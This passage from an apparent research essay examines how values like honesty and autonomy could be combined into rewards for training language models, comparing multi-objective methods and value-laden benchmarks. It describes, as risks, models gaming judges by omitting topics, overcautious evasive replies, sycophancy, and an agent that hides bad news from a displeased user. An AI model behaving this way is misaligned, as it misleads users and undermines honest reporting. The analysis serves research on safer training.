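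In one hypothetical case, a company's new AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The rules would require the company to redesign the system before expanding it. They would also block the reassuring reply to the would-be founder. That reply scores 0.1 on honesty, so it fails any reasonable threshold, and it loses its lead if honesty counts more than 1.8 times as much as each other value.

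The conditions protect people more than the formula does, but they suit a committee better than a training run, because a committee can reject a system, ask for changes and argue about the thresholds. Ruan and colleagues have not tested the framework. They say it is not a ready-made reward function, but they also call for building flourishing directly into what AI systems optimise.

### If the scores became training targets

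The three benchmarks scored finished models, so their results do not show what would happen if developers used the benchmarks for training. But their scoring rules and the experiments on combined rewards allow some predictions.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark sets negative totals to zero, which would remove information that training needs. If four of a model's eight replies to a prompt are harmful and the other four are useless refusals, all eight score 0. GRPO then gives every reply an advantage of zero, so training on that prompt doesn't teach the model to avoid the harmful replies.

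A model could also raise some scores by leaving out relevant topics. The benchmark grades a financial answer on relationships only if the judge considers the answer relevant to them. Suppose nine such answers score 80 and a tenth, which mentions family in passing, scores 40, for an average of 76. If the model leaves family out of the tenth answer and the judge therefore doesn't grade it on relationships, the average rises to 80, although the advice is less complete. A developer could fix this by giving relevant topics a zero when a reply omits them, but the model might then mention family, faith and character whether or not the user wants it to.

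A reward based on ImpactBench could make a model overly cautious if it gave undesirable behaviours a large weight, because a very short or evasive reply avoids most of them. Something similar happened when Maura-Rivero and colleagues flattened the reward for harmlessness and their model began to dodge questions. Models already do well on HumaneBench by default, so their behaviour may vary too little to train on. Adding prompts that tell a model to ignore people's interests would give a stronger signal, but the model might learn to resist only instructions worded like the ones in training.

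Training a model on any of these scores would also teach it to produce answers its judge rates highly, with the same risks as any grader that can be exploited. The small Llama model scored well on health advice, which suggests that a model could do so without knowing much about health.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 with special data on personal guidance and found that it was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. It also found improvements in other areas. This is encouraging evidence that developers can reduce a specific fault, although the two models may differ in other ways. Anthropic measured what the model wrote, not how its users' relationships fared, and says it is still unclear how to measure good guidance.

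Training on people's later well-being would avoid the judge, but the signal is slow and weak. To detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations four times out of five, a simple comparison would need about 1,570 people in each group, although surveying the same people repeatedly reduces that number. A developer could run such an experiment to choose between two finished models. But GRPO requires a score for every reply, and a developer couldn't survey 3,000 people for weeks to score each one.

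## Can training keep the values separate?

GRPO needs a score for every reply, but a developer doesn't have to choose one set of weights before training and apply it to everyone. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to this practice because engineers have to guess what other people want and how changing the weights will change behaviour.

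A single total also makes it hard to find out why a system acted as it did. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner wants to know why it didn't swerve. If the robot learned only a total, the owner might find out only that swerving would have lowered it by 3.451. If the robot kept separate estimates, the owner could see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute that estimate, or the judgement that such a small risk to the dog outweighed the vase.

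### Separate estimates until the moment of action

Many reinforcement learning systems rely on Q-values, which estimate how much reward an agent will collect in future if it takes a given action now. Multi-objective Q-learning keeps a list of them for every action, with one entry per value. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general version, which in outline works like this:

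1. For each possible action, the agent adds the reward it has already collected on each value to the Q-value for that value. The result is a list of expected totals.
2. A utility function turns each action's list into one number, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest number.
3. The agent receives a list of rewards, one per value.
4. It corrects each Q-value separately, using the reward for that value and the estimate of what will follow.

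The values become one number only in step 2. But a developer can't simply swap in a new utility function later, because the stored estimates are based on the agent continuing to use the old one to make choices.

The lists can also lead the agent to choose a worse action, because each Q-value is an average over all possible outcomes. Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value function interference. In their simplest test, utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. Their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of only 5. The agent therefore prefers an action that always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, the agent settled on this worse action in all but one run.

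The average scores for each value can look balanced even when no single outcome is. This is a problem for a rule that protects a person's lowest score, but not for a weighted sum. To apply the lowest-score rule correctly, an agent would have to estimate which combinations of scores people end up with, as well as the average for each value.

Developers seldom train language models this way. GRPO stores no Q-values, so the values have to meet somewhere else.

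### A set of policies to choose from

A developer who doesn't know the right weights can train several policies and choose among them later. Hayes and colleagues divide the work into learning, selection and execution. In the learning phase, an algorithm looks for a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function people might have. In the selection phase, someone compares the policies' results and picks one to run.

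When the score is a weighted sum of the values, the set of policies can be small. If the would-be founder's assistant can write only the reassuring reply or the balanced one, and the other three values have equal weights, two policies are enough. One always sends the reassuring reply, for people who weight honesty less than 1.8 times as much as each of the other values. The other always sends the balanced reply, for people who weight honesty more than that.

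The simplest method is to train a model for each of many weightings of the values, but the number of weightings grows fast as values are added. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two values, 286 ways to divide it among four, and 92,378 ways to divide it among ten, the number of basic human values listed in one well-known theory. In their overview of multi-objective methods, Vamplew and colleagues note that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four.

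### Weights chosen at the time of use

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, cut the cost to one training run per value. They start with one pre-trained model, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters, which are the numbers inside the network. With two values, the blend is:

blended parameters = λ × parameters of the honesty copy + (1 − λ) × parameters of the autonomy copy

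A user can change λ without any more training. Averaging two networks usually works if they began as copies of the same pre-trained model, because they stay close enough to each other; otherwise it could easily produce nonsense. When Rame and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write summaries, blends of two copies did about as well as models trained separately for many weightings. On a measure where lower is better, the blends scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while separate training scored 0.340 and 1.186.

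If the blends do trace out the Pareto front, some blend is best for any user whose preferences form a weighted sum of the values. That guarantee doesn't cover a user who requires a minimum level of honesty. Each copy also learns from a score that omits every other value, so the autonomy copy isn't rewarded for staying honest, and a blend that includes it may be less honest as a result.

Newer methods train a single model on many weightings. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) leave the original model unchanged and add a small trainable component, called an adapter, for each value. At each training step, their method, LambdaMix, picks a pair of weights such as 0.7 and 0.3. It mixes the adapters in those proportions to write replies, then weights the rewards by the same numbers.

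LambdaMix was tested on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. At least one LambdaMix setting dominated every setting of every other method tested. Moving the weight from one end of its range to the other changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for a model trained to follow weights given in its prompt. When training varied the mix of adapters but always rewarded both values equally, the change shrank to 0.12 points. A model therefore has to be rewarded according to each weighting during training to be able to follow it.

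| Method | Training runs | Replies written in training | Added parameters (millions) | Weightings offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 | Any |
| Weights stated in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 | Any |
| Averaging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 | Any |
| One model per weighting | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 | Five |

Stated weights worked much better in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), where prompts open with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Some weightings are harder to learn than others, depending on the values, so the paper's method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting training towards the weightings on which the model currently does worst. MAESTRO took 8.95 hours to train a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on one graphics processor, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups and 101.94 for eleven separate models. It also had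 the best Pareto front on most tasks. Neither paper tests the other's method, so it isn't clear which is better.

Telling a model how to weight different values has little effect unless the model has been trained to follow such weights. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of values, and it could then follow weights for a different pair over a range four to five times as wide as the original model's. *MATO* (2026) also finds that weights in a prompt give limited control without training. The models in these tests were small, and today's strongest models may follow such instructions better.

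A dial that works on average can still surprise a user in a particular conversation. Karouzos and Aletras asked their model about manipulative marketing techniques at three settings:

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The reply scored as less harmful with no weight on harmlessness than with equal weights. LambdaMix's tests also cover only two values at a time, and MAESTRO's cover at most three.

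*One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes controllability, where a model's behaviour follows the preferences a user states, from alignment with one fixed preference. Controllability does not correct errors in how each value is scored. If a grader scores warmth as honesty, for example, a user who turns up honesty gets more warmth.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

LambdaMix and MAESTRO both add up weighted scores during training. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that this makes conflicting values compete within each update and leaves the model worse at all of them. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to write replies that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies share one network. To choose each word, the system takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for every possible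 next word and subtracts the negative policy's scores. Users can change the weights.

On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM scored 62.7 overall, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative, GDPO. Much of that lead came from putting answers in the required format. Accuracy was only 2.0 points higher on one test and 4.7 on the other. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM's overall lead over the best alternative was 0.6. PRISM also needs more computation as values are added. With four values, it runs five policies for every word.

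PRISM lets someone choose the weights after training, but in the ideal case they have the same effect as in a weighted sum. Liang and colleagues start with a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a shared penalty for failures, and a limit on how far the policy may move. They prove that the best policy for this goal is a product of separate policies, each trained without knowing the weights. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply to the founder, and the penalty is left out, the combined policy favours the balanced reply once honesty's mixing weight is more than 1.8 times each of the others, exactly as a weighted sum would. The negative policy also learns from a single score that combines all the rewards, and no user sets how that score treats a failure on honesty compared with one on autonomy.

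### Written principles and a judge

In constitutional training, developers write principles instead of assigning numerical weights to values. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles. A judge model then compares answers against the principles, and its judgements replace many of the human ratings used in reinforcement learning.

Those verdicts are also scores, and GRPO uses them like any other number. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that when principles conflict, the judge becomes a "black-box moral arbiter". If the judge ranks the balanced reply to the founder higher, its verdict gives up 0.3 on each of three values to gain 0.5 on honesty, at an exchange rate nobody has stated.

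The defence is that a judge, unlike fixed weights, can fit its verdict to the case. It can give autonomy more weight when the founder knows about the flaw than when they don't, by following a principle such as "leave the decision to the user, once they have the facts". It can also consider whether the flaw is fatal or trivial.

The objection and the defence can both be right, since an unstated rule may be better than a stated one. But people lose the chance to dispute it the way Ravallion could dispute the price of a year of life. Developers can recover part of the rule by testing the judge on pairs of replies. One reply could lead by 0.3 on each of three values and the other on honesty, with the honesty lead widened until the verdict changes. If it changes at 0.45, honesty counts twice as much in that case as the other three values do on average. Repeating the test would show whether that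 rate varies with something relevant, such as how much the user could lose, or something irrelevant, such as which reply comes first.

Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that Laukkonen and colleagues list, searches for the principles that best reproduce a set of past verdicts. Even principles that reproduce those verdicts well might not match verdicts on the unusual replies that a model learns to write during training.

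Developers can also let the public write the charter. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic recruited about a thousand people, chosen to be demographically representative, to draft principles for a model. Training on those principles reduced several kinds of social bias without lowering benchmark scores. But a charter can win wide agreement because it doesn't settle what to do when its principles conflict. Nearly everyone can endorse both "be honest" and "respect people's choices" and still disagree about what to tell the founder.

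### Who makes the trade-off, and when

Even if training keeps the values separate until the last step, each update moves the model in a single direction. If a model can write only two replies to the founder, an update can make the balanced one more likely, less likely or leave its probability unchanged, but it can't raise that probability for honesty and lower it for autonomy at the same time. MAESTRO, for instance, estimates a separate advantage for each value, then adds the advantages using the stated weights just before it updates the model.

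A model that takes as input the weights a user gives each value can learn to answer differently for different weights. For any given set of weights, though, training still favours one reply over the other. If the model can write a reply that is better on every value, no trade-off is needed, but a plain sum of the scores would also have favoured that reply.

Avoiding scalarization therefore can't mean avoiding trade-offs. It can mean changing who makes them, and whether anyone can see and revise them.

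| Approach | Who makes the trade-off | When | How to see it | How to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Developer | Before training | Read the weights, if published | Train again |
| Set of policies | Whoever picks a policy | After training | Compare the policies' results | Pick another policy |
| Blended models or stated weights | User, or the company offering the model | At each use | Look at the setting and try it out | Change the setting |
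| Judge with principles | Judge model | At each verdict in training | Test the judge | Change the principles or the judge, then train again |

In every row, the developer still decides which values have a channel, how graders score them and how far any dial turns.

### Standards instead of preferences

*Positive Alignment* argues that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal". Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system optimised for one proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the lives it is meant to improve, because a good life can include struggle, moral conflict and even suffering. They want people and communities to set the goals themselves. In one of their examples, a parent buys a package of values for homeschooling from an educational charity and adds it to a general-purpose model.

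This is a good argument against one fixed proxy for everyone, but it doesn't show how to train a model without combining scores. The paper recommends, among other methods, reward models that score honesty and helpfulness separately, but a developer who uses them still needs a rule for replies that score well on one and badly on the other. The homeschooling package would need such a rule too. The paper accepts that when values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI system means making a moral choice.

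*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) questions whether preferences should be the target. It points out that people who rate replies for harmlessness are applying a standard rather than reporting what they personally want, so their ratings are evidence of what the standard requires. An assistant should therefore meet the standards that suit its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A good business adviser would mention a fatal flaw whatever weight the client put on honesty. Role standards settle the founder's case more firmly than weights do, but good advisers still disagree about how blunt to be and how much detail to give.

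In full-stack alignment, a 2025 proposal that *Positive Alignment* takes up, Edelman and colleagues call for "thick" models of value, which record the practices, roles and norms that give a value its meaning. A thin model might contain only "autonomy, weight 0.25". A thick one might add that when someone is thinking of quitting a job, respecting their autonomy means making sure they know the main risks and then leaving the decision to them. A grader using that description would mark the reassuring reply down on autonomy, as would a grader who counted informed choice. But a grader with a thick model would still have to decide how much autonomy makes up for a lost friendship.

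The proposal is "full-stack" because it also covers the organisations and institutions around a model. A company that earns more when people chat longer has a reason to make the flattering setting the default, no matter how carefully its researchers have described autonomy. Facebook's staff knew how to reduce false content, but the company was reluctant to accept a lower engagement score.

### Weights that people would regret

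If users set the weights, some will ask for things they later wish they hadn't. Users at first gave good ratings to the Claude conversations that Anthropic thought might weaken users' control over their own decisions. A system that adjusts to people's reactions could make this worse. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that watches the user after each action and, if the user seems displeased, apologises and switches to a policy that better fits what the user seems to want. If the founder frowned at the bad news, such an agent might leave it out next time.

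Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting people authorise an assistant to hold them to their own longer-term goals, rather than having a company define those goals. The founder might say, on a calm day, "tell me when I'm wrong, even if I argue". The assistant would then stay candid when they came back excited and wanting praise. But a later request may be a real change of mind. Letting people change the setting after a day's delay would respect a lasting change without giving in to a passing mood.

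It would also help to let people choose between results instead of numerical weights. The founder who gave all four values equal weight didn't know this would hide the flaw in the plan. An assistant can't show how it would respond to the founder's own plan under each setting without revealing the flaw, but it can show how it responded to someone else's.

Developers can also limit which settings users can choose. Karouzos and Aletras point out that their method lets users turn harmlessness down, and recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where needed. There is a case for also limiting how far users can turn honesty down, even if honesty isn't ranked above the other values. Users can notice when an assistant is too blunt or wordy and change the setting, but those who have set honesty too low may never learn what the assistant left out, and so have no reason to change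 it back.

Such a limit could override a wish that someone has thought through, such as that of a seriously ill person who may not want to hear the odds. This person knows something is being left out and can ask for it at any time, while the founder who gets the reassuring reply doesn't know there is anything to ask about. A developer could let users decline information as long as the assistant never hides that it is holding something back.
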